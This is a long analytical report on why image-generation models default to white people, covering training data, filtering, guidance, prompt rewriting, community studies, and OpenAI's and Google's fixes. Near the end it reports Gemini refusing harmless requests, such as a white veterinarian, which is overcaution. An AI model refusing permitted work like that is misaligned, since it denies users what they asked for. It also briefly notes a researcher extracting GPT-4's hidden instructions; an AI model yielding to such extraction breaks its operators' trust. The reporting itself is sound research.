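Few makers of current image models publish their training pictures, so the best evidence comes from LAION-400M, an older public collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Leander Girrbach and colleagues ran software on the whole collection and found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the pictures to analyse. They trained a classifier to assign each person to one of seven racial or ethnic groups, or to "unclear" if the picture showed too little.

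The classifier labelled about 28% of the people white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It labelled more than half unclear. White people therefore made up at least about 55% of those who got a racial label. Their share of the whole collection could be higher or lower, because the people labelled unclear may have a different racial mix.

Two people checked the labels on 648 pictures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 with the classifier and 0.65 with each other. They often disagreed about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, so the exact white share is uncertain. However, when Girrbach and colleagues kept only the classifier's more confident labels, the white share rose.

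This majority is larger than white people's share of the world's population, but far below the 96% that Balestri found. If a model reproduced the mix of labelled people in LAION-400M, about six in ten of the people it generated would be white. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found a similar share (56% to 62%) when it gave Stable Diffusion job titles, although Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger collection. A near-total white default for "a person" must have some further cause, unless the pictures Google and OpenAI used for training have a much higher share of white people than LAION-400M.

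The captions also show which countries the pictures come from. Among pictures with people, the United States is named most often (603,457 pictures), followed closely by India (601,939). This may help explain why Indian participants in the study by Basu and colleagues found pictures generated from prompts that named no country so familiar. China is named more often than either country overall, but fewer than a quarter of those pictures show a person.

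These counts of country names probably understate the number of American pictures, because caption writers may not name a country they treat as the default. Someone who photographs a park in Ohio for American readers, for example, has little reason to add "in the United States" to the caption.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for topics that were unusually common in descriptions of each group. These included cricket, Bollywood and Indian religions for South Asian people, and ageing, pregnancy and flowers for white people. The researchers take the generic topics for white people as a sign that the collection treats them as the default. This is weak evidence, because the lists for white people also include ice hockey, surfing and beauty pageants. The method also favoured regional topics for the other groups, because the researchers found training examples for their classifier by searching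 captions for words linked to particular countries.

### How far the imbalance carries into models

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether imbalances in the data predict what a model draws, using sex rather than race. They took about 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the LAION-400M pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then generated 100 pictures per word with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion and compared the shares.

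Words that often accompany pictures of women in the data tend to produce women in the output. A straight line fitted to the results explained about 64% of the variation between words for both versions, and 57% to 71% in a similar test of CLIP, depending on which photographs the researchers used.

This is only indirect evidence about a default. The test measures whether a model ranks words in the same order as the data, from most male to most female. If a model drew 20 percentage points more men than the data for every word, its results would still fit a straight line perfectly, and those extra men would be the default. Something like this seems to have happened, because many words that mostly accompanied women in the data produced mostly men in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

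The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The claim that a white majority in the data causes a white default in the output therefore rests partly on an analogy with sex, and even for sex the evidence is a correlation. A stronger test would train the same model on several collections that differed only in their racial mix.

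In an experiment often cited as evidence of the effect of white training data, Elizabeth Miller, Amy Dawel and colleagues (2023) asked participants to judge which faces were human and which were AI-generated. According to the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, participants judged white AI faces to be human more often than photographs of real people, but this was not true of faces of people of colour. Dawel attributes the difference to algorithms trained disproportionately on white faces.

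That explanation is plausible, since a model with more examples of a group should draw it more convincingly. But the experiment didn't test it, because it compared finished faces without varying the training mix. The generated white faces also tended to be unusually well proportioned, which participants mistook for a sign that they were human. The experiment concerns how convincing a white face looks, not how often a model draws one when nobody asks for it.

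Dawel also says that AI tools for making professional headshots have changed the skin and eye colour of people of colour to those of white people. This failure is closer to a default, since the users had supplied photographs of themselves and the tools already had that information. The university's statement gives no figures for how often this happens.

### What filtering removes

People who build training datasets discard most of the image-text pairs they collect from the web. A common method, used for LAION, is to keep the pairs that CLIP scores as the best matches, but CLIP itself tends not to label white faces by race.

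*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong et al., 2024) tested what such a filter removes from CommonPool, another large web collection. The filter was more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions. It also removed underrepresented groups at higher rates than overrepresented ones, widening existing gaps. Even a small difference in these rates can change a dataset's makeup. For example, a hypothetical filter that kept 30% of one group's pictures and 20% of another's would turn a 60:40 mix into 69:31.

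Many developers also keep only pictures with English captions. *No Filter* (2024), by Pouget and colleagues, found that this made CLIP-like models worse at recognising other cultures and the surroundings of poorer households. Standard benchmarks based on Western pictures did not reveal the loss, so an engineer who chose filters by those benchmarks could make the collection more Western while believing it had improved.

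The two studies show how filtering can make an imbalance worse, but neither generated pictures from prompts like "a person", so they don't measure how much of the white default filtering causes.

### What the captions leave out

The right benchmark for the prompt "a person" is the share of white people in pictures with similarly bare captions, not in the collection as a whole. If caption writers follow the habit that Waugh described, that share will be higher than in the rest of the collection.

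There is indirect evidence that training captions mention race less often for white people than for others. BLIP's captions, for example, never mentioned the race of a white volunteer. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), by Garcia and colleagues, used 4,614 captions from the web as prompts for Stable Diffusion. Captions with neutral words such as "person", "student" or "couple" tended to produce white men, a pattern the paper illustrates with sample pictures. A direct test, which the new labels make possible, would count how often captions in LAION-400M mention race for each group.

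The wrong benchmark can make a model seem to exaggerate imbalances in its training data more than it does. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in various jobs with its training pictures in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). At first the model seemed to amplify the imbalance between men and women, but the training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and left out gender. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), accounting for this difference removed much of the apparent amplification, but not all of it.

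### How guidance can enlarge a majority

A setting called the guidance scale controls how strictly a model follows the prompt. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction using the prompt and another using an empty prompt. It then moves from the second prediction towards the first, and usually well past it:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + *w* × (prompt prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

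Here *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 1, the model uses only the prompt prediction. Higher values give sharper pictures that match the prompt better but vary less. The usual setting is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2.

In an idealised version of the process, the chance of getting picture *x* for caption *c* is proportional to

*p*(*x*) · *p*(*c* | *x*)^*w*

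The first term is how common the picture is in what the model has learned, and the second is how likely such a picture is to have the caption. Raising the second term to the power *w* magnifies any difference in how people caption pictures of different groups.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that group A makes up 60% of the pictures of people and group B 40%. Writers caption pictures of group A "a person" 10% of the time, but do so only 5% of the time for group B, because they usually name its race. Group A's share of the output for "a person" is then

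0.6 × 0.10^*w* / (0.6 × 0.10^*w* + 0.4 × 0.05^*w*)

This is 75% at *w* = 1 and 98% at *w* = 5. The table compares this example with two variations, one with equal numbers of pictures and one with equal captioning.

| Guidance scale | Group A's share, original example | If each group had half the pictures | If both groups were captioned "a person" equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 60% |
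| 2 | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 60% |
| 5 | 98% | 97% | 60% |

Group A still takes up almost the whole output when the collection has equal numbers of pictures of each group, so balancing a collection would do little if the captions stayed the same. Guidance has no effect on the 60% majority if the captioning is equal. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, under the idealised formula, the guidance scale doesn't change the mix of groups if the caption fits pictures of each group equally well.

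Real models only approximate the formula. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) proved that two standard methods of generating pictures do not produce the mix the formula predicts. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what guidance does in a simplified model. It exaggerates the features that set the requested subject apart and pulls the results towards a single picture, the one the model would reach if its starting noise were all zeros. They found both effects in large image models, though the pull towards one picture was limited. If that picture showed a white person, guidance could increase the share of white people in the results even without any difference in captions.

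### Measured effects of guidance

Kim and colleagues first tested guidance on pictures of handwritten digits, where they could control the data. Each digit stood for a job, and its colour, red or green, stood for sex. The share of red in the training data ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance setting of *w* = 1, the generated shares were within about 2 percentage points of the training data. The gap grew as guidance increased, with about two thirds of the change occurring between the two lowest settings. In this experiment, the model had learned the data almost correctly, and guidance caused most of the exaggeration.

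They then generated faces for 33 jobs with three image models. As the guidance scale for FLUX.2 went from 1 to 5, the share of women in a job varied by 15.9 percentage points on average. In jobs that are mostly male in the United States, stronger guidance raised the share of men in 96% of the comparisons. In mostly female jobs, it raised the share of women in only 40%.

The difference arises because guidance pushes the picture away from what the model draws for an empty prompt. Kim and colleagues infer that FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 lean towards women when the prompt is empty, so guidance tends to push towards men. Under the idealised formula, if an empty prompt gave 62% women and a job title gave 55% without guidance, a guidance scale of 5 would reduce the share of women for that job to 28%. Guidance can therefore either enlarge a small majority or turn it into a minority.

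The results for race are mixed too. Kim and colleagues sorted Stable Diffusion 3's faces into white, Black, Asian and Indian, and found that changing the guidance scale altered the racial mix for a job by about 20 percentage points on average. With stronger guidance, the largest group's share rose for authors, but the white share fell for singers. So guidance strongly affects the racial mix, but it doesn't always favour white people. The test used job titles, so it doesn't show how guidance affects images of "a person".

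Roos and colleagues found that a single trained model can reduce or exaggerate the imbalance in its data, depending on the settings used to generate images. One of their models was trained on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Its output was less stereotyped than the data with weak guidance and few steps, but more stereotyped with strong guidance. Changing only the number of steps varied the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" between 94.9% and 98.7%.

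An audit result therefore describes a model at particular settings. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that testing many settings takes a lot of computation, because each one needs a new batch of pictures. They propose training a small model to predict the results instead. For a narrow question like the default for "a person", a few thousand pictures from an open model at *w* = 1 and at its usual setting would be enough. The main difficulty is that pictures made with little guidance are often poor, which makes the faces harder to label.

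### What prompt revision adds

The evidence on prompt revision concerns culture more than race. Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts that starts from 280 plain descriptions in English, 20 in each of 14 subject areas such as housing, politics and fashion. Each description also has 31 versions, each naming a country or territory and written in a language used there, with 15 languages in all. The researchers sent the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten prompts.

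They calculated two scores for each of the 31 pairings of place and language. The markedness score is the measure of change that was lowest for the United States and highest for Finland. If **e**₀ is the embedding of the rewritten plain prompt and **e**ₚ that of the version naming the place, the score is

markedness = 1 − cos(**e**₀, **e**ₚ)

averaged over the prompts. The flattening score is the average of two shares. One is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place, meaning that the system adds those words often for that place but rarely for others. The other is the share of prompts that receive at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words.

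Switzerland was among the most flattened places, with scores above 0.48 in German, French and Italian on every system. Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 on GPT Image. Only 15% to 22% of the vocabulary added for these two countries was distinctive, but at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts. These were mostly words like "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". In one example from Australia, DALL·E 3 revised "an opposition politician" to put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in the foreground.

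Switzerland's flattening adds to the evidence that the default is more American than generally Western. But flattening seems to be partly separate from the default, because Germany and Romania were among the least flattened countries.

Because the baseline prompt is always in English, Finland's high markedness score could partly reflect how the systems handle Finnish. Translation can't be the whole explanation, since Germany had one of the lowest scores with prompts in German. Separating the effect of language from the effect of country would require comparing "a living room in Finland" with "a living room", both in Finnish.

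Language is a less likely explanation for flattening, because German prompts about Germany received some of the most varied vocabulary and German prompts about Switzerland some of the least. Both countries are rich, Western and at least partly German-speaking. Perhaps the difference arises because Switzerland has a stronger tourist image. That would also fit the lederhosen that Imagen added to Swiss scenes, since lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria.

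### Pictures from original and rewritten prompts

Rewritten prompts could contain clichés that the image model would have drawn anyway. To check this, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two open models that don't revise prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, and kept every other setting the same. Another AI model described the pictures, and the researchers compared the descriptions. They limited the test to English prompts for the United States, Britain, Australia and India, because changing the language can itself change a picture.

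Rewriting the prompts added clichés to the pictures. The word "jack", as in "Union Jack", appeared in the descriptions of 12% of FLUX.2's British pictures when the prompts were original and 40% when they were rewritten. For Australian pictures, "desert" rose from 0% to 14%. Rain, double-decker buses and telephone boxes also became more common in the British pictures, as did suburbs in the American ones. The same image model generated both sets, so the rewritten text must have caused these differences.

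The flattening scores also rose, on average from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because some individual scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers may have added the shares here instead.

The markedness scores are harder to interpret. With FLUX.2, rewriting moved the American pictures further from the baseline than those of any other country, even though the United States is supposed to be the default. Rewritten prompts are much longer and more detailed, and any extra detail can make a picture differ from one made with a short prompt. A useful control would be rewritten prompts of the same length without national symbols. The lists of added objects are better evidence, since a flag is clearly a national symbol.

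India is an exception to the main result. SDXL and FLUX.2 produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns). India's flattening score was already close to the highest in the test and hardly rose with rewriting. Removing the rewriting step would therefore leave many stereotypes of India in place. The same may be true of Finland, given the snowy forests that Holtermann and colleagues found.

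Urman and colleagues conclude that stereotypical vocabulary comes mostly from the revision step. This fits Britain and Australia, but their main test includes none of the countries with the highest markedness or flattening scores, which limits how far the result extends. They later ran a smaller test on Switzerland, comparing translated prompts, English prompts and rewritten English prompts. Rewriting again added clichés, including fondue and lederhosen. They did not exclude pictures in which the image model had misinterpreted the German, French or Italian prompt, so the test may overstate the effect of language.

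The test also used different image models from those in the commercial products. For pictures from the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The rest could come from the image models or from less distinctive words in the rewritten prompts.

None of this explains why "a person" is usually white. The downloadable models Proteus, SANA and Kolors draw mostly white faces even though they have no commercial step that revises prompts. A white default therefore does not require prompt revision, though revision could strengthen or weaken one. DALL·E 3 rewrote "a family" as an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man with short dark hair and khaki shorts and a woman with long brown hair and a white sundress,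 on a beach at sunset. The rewrite did not specify their race, so the image model determined it.

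## What people from the depicted communities report

Face-analysis software can count how many people in a batch of pictures look Asian, but it can't tell whether a Korean woman's make-up looks American or a man at a Bangladeshi festival is dressed like an Indian. People from those places can, so several research teams have interviewed them, held workshops with them and watched them write prompts. These studies are better at showing which mistakes matter to people than how often a model makes them.

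### Details that software would miss

The earliest of these studies, *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), included 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Most were academics or worked in museums and the arts. After a first group discussion, the participants suggested prompts. The researchers, all from Google, turned their suggestions into 120 prompts and ran them on DALL·E, Stable Diffusion and two Google models, Imagen and Parti. In a second discussion, each participant commented on four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

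Obvious failures included American-looking churches for "a photo of a house of worship" and white toddlers in Western grocery shops for "toddler in marketplace". White people also appeared when the prompt mentioned Lahore or the Hindu festival of Holi. Other failures took local knowledge to spot. Pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours people killed in 1952 while demanding recognition for Bengali, contained writing in Hindi. The models illustrated the Bangladeshi war of independence with men in turbans, who one participant thought looked more like Indian soldiers.

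For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with 25 Indians and used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate pictures in front of them from the participants' own prompts. Participants noticed errors that an automatic check for "a sari" or "an Indian dancer" would have missed. In the pictures for "Indian dance", they recognised the poses of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, but the dancers' ornaments sat above the forehead instead of near the back of the head, where Odissi dancers wear them. Other pictures showed southern saris draped in a northern style.

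A model can make mistakes like these about any culture that appears too rarely in its training data, so they don't necessarily show a Western default. The images of churches and white toddlers are better evidence of one, because their prompts named no culture.

### What people expect "a person" to look like

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) showed 133 online participants from many countries 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made from the plain prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". Each participant chose 20 and arranged them in a diamond-shaped grid, with the picture that best matched their expectations alone at the top and the one that matched least alone at the bottom. The researchers also measured how typical each picture was of the model's output by calculating its similarity to the other 49.

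The picture that participants most often put in the top two rows was only the 40th most typical. Thirty-nine of the 133 participants put the third most typical picture at the very bottom. Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan conclude that what the model draws differs widely from what people expect.

The rankings don't show that race caused the gap, because participants may have rejected a picture for a distorted face or an odd expression. Participants also didn't agree on an ideal, and only 14 people ranked the favourite picture first. Because everyone had to choose from the same 50 pictures, the task couldn't show whether the person they had expected was missing from the set.

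In 14 interviews, researchers showed people who already used Stable Diffusion two sets of pictures, mostly meant to depict people of their own nationality or gender. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set, and said Canada was no longer a country of "tall white guys with beards". A Bangladeshi woman from an Indigenous community thought the pictures of Bangladeshi women were fairly accurate, but none of them looked like her.

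### Defaults within defaults

Naming a country didn't help these two people, because the models had a default for the country too. Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues saw the same pattern in pictures of South Asia. Those from Pakistan and Bangladesh said that the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" looked Indian. Pictures of "Indian women" and "Indian food" looked upper-caste and North Indian. One participant, an academic, was a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy. She pointed out that even the prompt "a Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" produced an upper-caste celebration.

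Image-generation models can treat the same group as an exception in one comparison and as the default in another. They treat "Indian" as a special case of "person", but seem to treat it as the default for "South Asian". Even when a model avoids the Western default, people from small minorities may still find another group treated as the default.

Ghosh and colleagues also conclude that Stable Diffusion treats North Indian Hinduism as the default form of Indianness. Their evidence supports this better for weddings and festivals than for other subjects. Odissi dance comes from eastern India, and one participant thought the people in the pictures of an "Indian couple" looked South Indian. The groups saw only four pictures per prompt. About 14% of Indians are Muslim, so if a model drew festivals in proportion to the population, a set of four pictures would include no Muslim festival more than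 half the time (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55). A group's absence is stronger evidence when it persists across many prompts or when the prompt asks for that group.

### Western features on East Asian faces

A default can also affect how a model draws a group the user asked for. In *Imagining the Far East*, Lan, An and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese participants, with an average age of 23, to create pictures of an attractive East Asian woman with DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. They wrote their own prompts, made 675 pictures, and then said whether they saw any bias in each one. They were satisfied with 43.7% of the pictures, and nobody got a satisfactory one on the first attempt.

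| Type of bias | Times reported | Most common complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Westernization | 144 | Western-style make-up (27), bony or sharp faces (24) |
| Sexualization and feminization | 64 | Revealing clothes (15), porcelain skin (12) |
| Overused or misused cultural symbols | 63 | Ancient or exotic items (25), mixed-up countries (22) |
| Racial stereotype | 13 | Slanted eyes (13) |

Participants who complained about the make-up mentioned thick lashes, heavy eyeshadow and broad eyebrows. One Chinese participant changed her prompt to correct the eyebrows but saw no real improvement. A race classifier would presumably label most of the women in these images Asian, so an audit that only counted faces by race would miss the problem.

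Some of the complaints fit the label "Westernization" poorly. Lan and colleagues include 15 complaints about tanned or brown skin, and one participant objected that a woman looked Southeast Asian. These participants preferred fair skin, so their complaints may reflect East Asian beauty standards more than a white default. The task encouraged such complaints by asking for an *attractive* woman. It was also hard for a model to draw eyes that participants would accept, since they saw double eyelids as Western and narrow, upturned eyes as a racist cliché.

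The study had no comparison group either. If Americans had asked the same models for images of attractive American women, they might also have complained about heavy make-up and sharp cheekbones. A general tendency toward glamour, perhaps learned from advertising, would then explain the images of East Asian women.

### Trying to prompt around the default

Every woman in the pictures of a "middle-class Indian family" wore a sari, so the Indian focus groups tried rewriting the prompt. "Indian people in Western attire" still produced mostly women in saris, and "Indian women in suits" produced only women in saris. These failures are harder to attribute to chance than a missing festival, because the prompts asked for other clothes.

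In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Groote and Riccio (2026) watched ten artists of seven nationalities work with Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist first described a picture they wanted, then tried up to ten times to generate it while thinking aloud. The model drew white people for "AI research expert", "cafe owner" and "gay man".

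One artist added "No white person" to her prompt for an AI researcher, and the model still produced a white woman. "No glasses" failed too, so the problem may be negation rather than a racial default. Image models often handle negation badly, and mentioning something can make it more likely to appear. When the artist asked for a Japanese researcher instead, she got one, but the setting changed from a bright office to one where it was dark outside, which she took as a reference to Japanese overwork.

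De Groote and Riccio call this a secondary bias, a new stereotype that appears when a user corrects the first one. In their other main example, the prompt described a café owner as tired after a long shift. A blonde owner smiled and posed, while Gambian and Latin American owners looked serious and busy. The artist thought the model glamorised white women and associated the others with labour. But a serious face fits the prompt better, so the picture of the blonde woman was the less accurate one. The difference could also be chance, because there were so few pictures of each woman.

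The clearest result is how much work the artists had to do. One Argentinian artist tried repeatedly to get a clothed gay man who was neither white nor muscular. Asking for a man "fully clothed" didn't work, and the artist succeeded only after moving the scene to the Japanese mountains in winter. An artist from Pakistan avoided naming a religious figure because he feared a caricature. A count of finished pictures leaves out these difficulties. To show that some people face more of them than others, a study would have to give the same number of attempts to people whose intended subject matches the default.

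### Disagreement about defaults and harm

Some participants did not object to defaults in themselves. An Indian man from a city told Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan that rural pictures of Indians made sense, since most Indians live in the countryside, though he had hoped for one or two pictures of people like him. The Indian focus groups also weren't much bothered when "Indian woman" produced village women, but they were offended when "Indian woman from South Bombay", one of the country's richest areas, produced much the same picture.

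The same view came up in Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, which involved 59 people from 19 countries. In online workshops, 34 of them discussed pictures made with Google's Gemini. A "standard breakfast" was nearly always bacon and eggs. Most participants found this a problem, but some accepted that a vague prompt needs some default and objected only to its always being Western. This is a more defensible complaint than a demand for no default at all, because a picture of breakfast has to contain some kind of food. (The workshops also produced proposals for other defaults, such as taking the user's location into account.)

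Participants also disagreed about what was harmful. When Gemini generated a picture of children using technology in a Congolese village, a South African participant thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa, but a British participant disliked how regimented the children looked compared with the relaxed, museum-like scene the model had generated when the prompt didn't mention Africa.

Kiden and colleagues then had small groups from eight countries rate 312 pictures of their own cultures. The raters saw stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group called every picture of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the clichés matched the image Switzerland promotes to tourists. The Ugandan group called 60% of its pictures demeaning and feared they would keep tourists away. Grass-thatched huts, for example, appeared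 even in pictures of the capital, Kampala. People seem to mind a stereotype less when it is flattering and their country has other ways to present itself.

Raters from the same country often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their average agreement was 0.53 for Pakistan and 0.42 for Ireland, but only 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before relying on such ratings.

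Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. Only the German-speaking member of the Swiss group noticed that a "Swiss" man was wearing Bavarian lederhosen, while the French speakers found the picture coherent. Averaging their scores would hide the most accurate answer. Other disagreements reflected people's circumstances. Irish participants who lived abroad were more annoyed by the constant pints of Guinness than those in Ireland, because they had met the same stereotype in person. Neither reaction is more correct, so reporting a single "Irish view" of the pictures would be misleading.

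### How far the reports can be generalised

None of these studies measures how common a failure is. The focus groups saw a few pictures per prompt, and Qadri and colleagues say theirs was not a systematic evaluation of the models. The percentages from Lan and colleagues and from Kiden and colleagues describe how particular people rated particular pictures, not how often the models fail in ordinary use.

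The participants were also more alert to bias than most users. Qadri and colleagues recruited partly through academic mailing lists on South Asia, and they think their participants were probably mostly urban and upper-class. In the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues, 29 of the 34 participants described themselves as experts, and in the rating exercise about a third of the raters were the researchers themselves. De Groote and Riccio asked the artists to choose subjects they expected the model to stereotype, misrepresent or censor, which is a sensible way to find failures but means they will be overrepresented.

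Researchers sometimes influenced the reactions they recorded. In the interviews by Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, a Venezuelan woman saw that 8 of the 50 pictures of women from her country were black squares. The interviewers explained that a filter had blocked these pictures as sexual, and had done so for only a few of the prompts. She was so angry that she couldn't speak for several minutes. Her anger was reasonable, but a user at home would have seen the squares without this explanation.

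The models are old. Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022, and even the artists' study, published in 2026, used a model from 2024. The Gemini pictures are from 2025, and many of the later ones looked very similar, perhaps because the app was reusing parts of earlier results. Balestri's audit suggests that the white default for "a person" persisted into 2026, but newer models may well depict saris or Odissi ornaments better.

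### Whether the pictures change the people who see them

These interviews and workshops record only what people say about the pictures, but a few experiments test whether the pictures change beliefs or behaviour. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes randomised trials in which seeing inclusive sets of AI-generated faces made people less biased about race and gender, and seeing non-inclusive sets made them more biased. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no detectable difference. This is the most direct evidence that an unrepresentative set of generated faces can affect attitudes to race.

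An experiment on gender found only half of that pattern. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 1,881 participants, who viewed Stable Diffusion pictures of people in 12 jobs, such as physicist and nurse. The researchers controlled how many of the people shown were women, then measured how strongly participants associated brilliance with men by timing how quickly they sorted words.

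Pictures that matched the stereotype didn't strengthen this association, compared with pictures of objects such as books and phones. Pictures that reversed the stereotype weakened it, and an even mix of men and women had no significant effect. Sim and colleagues suggest the bias was already so strong that a few more stereotyped pictures made little difference. The same could be true of a white default in countries where most pictures already show white people. Fewer than 5% of participants said they preferred the reversed pictures, and most wanted either the real proportions of men and women or a more even mix.

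Participants in the interviews most feared the effect on the people left out, which neither experiment tests. A Bangladeshi participant in the study by Qadri and colleagues worried that children growing up abroad would lose their sense of being Bangladeshi if pictures kept presenting Indian culture as theirs. An experimenter could start by asking Bangladeshi teenagers in Britain to make pictures for a school project, giving half of them a model that depicts Bangladesh accurately, and comparing how the two groups describe their own culture afterwards.

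## Attempts to change the default, and what should replace it

OpenAI and Google have both tried to make their image generators show a wider range of people. Engineers can change who appears for a neutral prompt, but the change can easily affect prompts where it doesn't belong. They also have to decide what mix of people to show instead, a question that critics of the white default can leave open.

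### The words OpenAI added to prompts

In July 2022, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain how it worked. The company reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, but it gave no starting figure, so the share of users saying this could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

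Users soon worked out that DALL·E 2 was adding words to their prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Any word added to the end of Zhang's prompt would complete the sentence and so become the text on the sign. The results were unlikely to be chance, because DALL·E 2 rarely drew readable words that weren't in its prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to the magazine that the system added a race and gender to such prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

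Offert and Phan comment that OpenAI had fixed the user rather than the model. That description is fair, because the image model kept its old default and the technique could work only when the system recognised that a prompt was about an unspecified person.

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI made the rewriting visible. ChatGPT already expanded short prompts into detailed ones that users could read. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more varied people.

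The details came out in December 2023, when Derek Leben got GPT-4 to print its instructions. Conitzer and Leben report that one rule required it to state a descent and gender for each person and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability". The examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so drawing evenly from that list would make a third of the people white and would never produce an East Asian person. In about 18 months, OpenAI had changed its target from reflecting the world's population to giving each group an equal share, apparently without announcing it.

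A developer's complaint suggests that these instructions were real, though a chatbot can invent instructions when a user asks for them. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), the developer asked DALL·E 3 in January 2024 for a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewritten prompt made the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, which is Leben's list without the duplicate. That same month, Conitzer found that the rule had disappeared from ChatGPT's instructions. He and Leben don't know why OpenAI removed it.

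According to OpenAI's card, rewriting had other side effects. It sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to nonhuman things. Naming one person's race could also change someone else's. In a concert scene where the violinist's race wasn't stated, calling the guitarist Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but calling him African did not affect her.

OpenAI could have rewritten prompts more thoroughly. On an internal test of how well the system followed its guidelines for describing people, the original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having a second language model revise the prompt again raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, giving up most of the available improvement, because the extra step would have made the product slower and more complicated. The scores are meaningful only in comparison with one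 another.

### Why Google paused Gemini's pictures of people

Google gave its Gemini app the ability to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew it three weeks later. Users had complained about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024).

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the official explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He denied that Google had wanted to exclude any group.

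These are different failures. Refusing a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" ignores the race the user stated. A request for a Viking doesn't state a race, but the context makes some races much more likely than others. A rule that checks only for racial words would treat that request the same as one for a firefighter, since neither contains any. Raghavan still defended the original aim, and said that people who ask for football players or for someone walking a dog may well want a range of people.

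He gives no figures, so nobody outside Google can tell how often Gemini made these mistakes, and complaints that spread online naturally feature the worst ones. He also doesn't say whether the "tuning" changed the image model (Imagen 2) or the prompts it received. Offert and Phan treat the episode as a failure of prompt revision, which is plausible, but Google's statement doesn't confirm it.

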